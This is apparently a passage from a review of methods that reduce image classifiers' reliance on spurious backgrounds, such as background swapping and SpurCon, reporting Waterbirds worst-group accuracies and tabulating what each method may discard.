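Some recent methods make classifiers trained with labels depend less on background. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) had people mark which patches belonged to the object in 287 Waterbirds pictures, about 5% of the training set. They used these pictures to train a network to separate objects from backgrounds. They then filled in the gaps left by the birds and pasted each bird onto varied backgrounds.

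They also tested a harder version of Waterbirds, with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water in the training data. Ordinary training reached 33.4% worst-group accuracy and GroupDRO 27.6%. Background swapping scored 13.1 points higher than the next best method, which reached 79.1%. Methods that give more weight to unusual combinations need examples of them, and editing can create those examples when they are missing. They trained the classifier with labels, starting from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, so the result does not show what background swapping would do in contrastive pretraining.

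In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a small network on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, using a contrastive loss with class labels. The loss brings together embeddings of the same class and gives the most weight to pairs that show the same species against different backgrounds. Experts label the background in a few pictures, and the program gives each remaining picture the background label whose average embedding is nearest.

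Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 58.1% for a linear classifier on the original embeddings to 87.1%. Simply giving more weight to rare groups raised it to 79.4%. The encoder never changed, so its embeddings must already have contained information about the kind of bird. The original classifier therefore failed largely because of how it used the embeddings, which a change to pretraining might not fix.

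### What each method may discard

Every method assumes something about which features are unwanted, even if it never names them.

| Method | Information needed | What it treats as unwanted | What it may discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased loss | Assumed frequency of the class | Part of the push from negatives | Differences between individual pictures |
| Detection and cancellation | None | Differences between pictures the encoder finds similar | Differences between similar classes, such as breeds of dog |
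| Hard negatives chosen with labels | Class labels | Differences within a class | Species, if the label is only "bird" |
| Implicit feature modification | None | Reliance on features that already separate a pair | No particular feature |
| Generated backgrounds | Automatic masks; class and background labels | Everything outside the object | Information about the scene |
| LateTVG | Balanced labels for the readout | Features that depend on small weights in late layers | Possibly fine details |
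| BayesNCL | None | Very common features | Common features that a later task needs |

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds cannot show most of these losses, because the task is only to tell landbirds from waterbirds. An encoder could fail to distinguish two species of gull and still get a perfect score. Of the tests of contrastive pretraining described here, only the Trifeature readouts measured several features at once and showed improvement in all of them.
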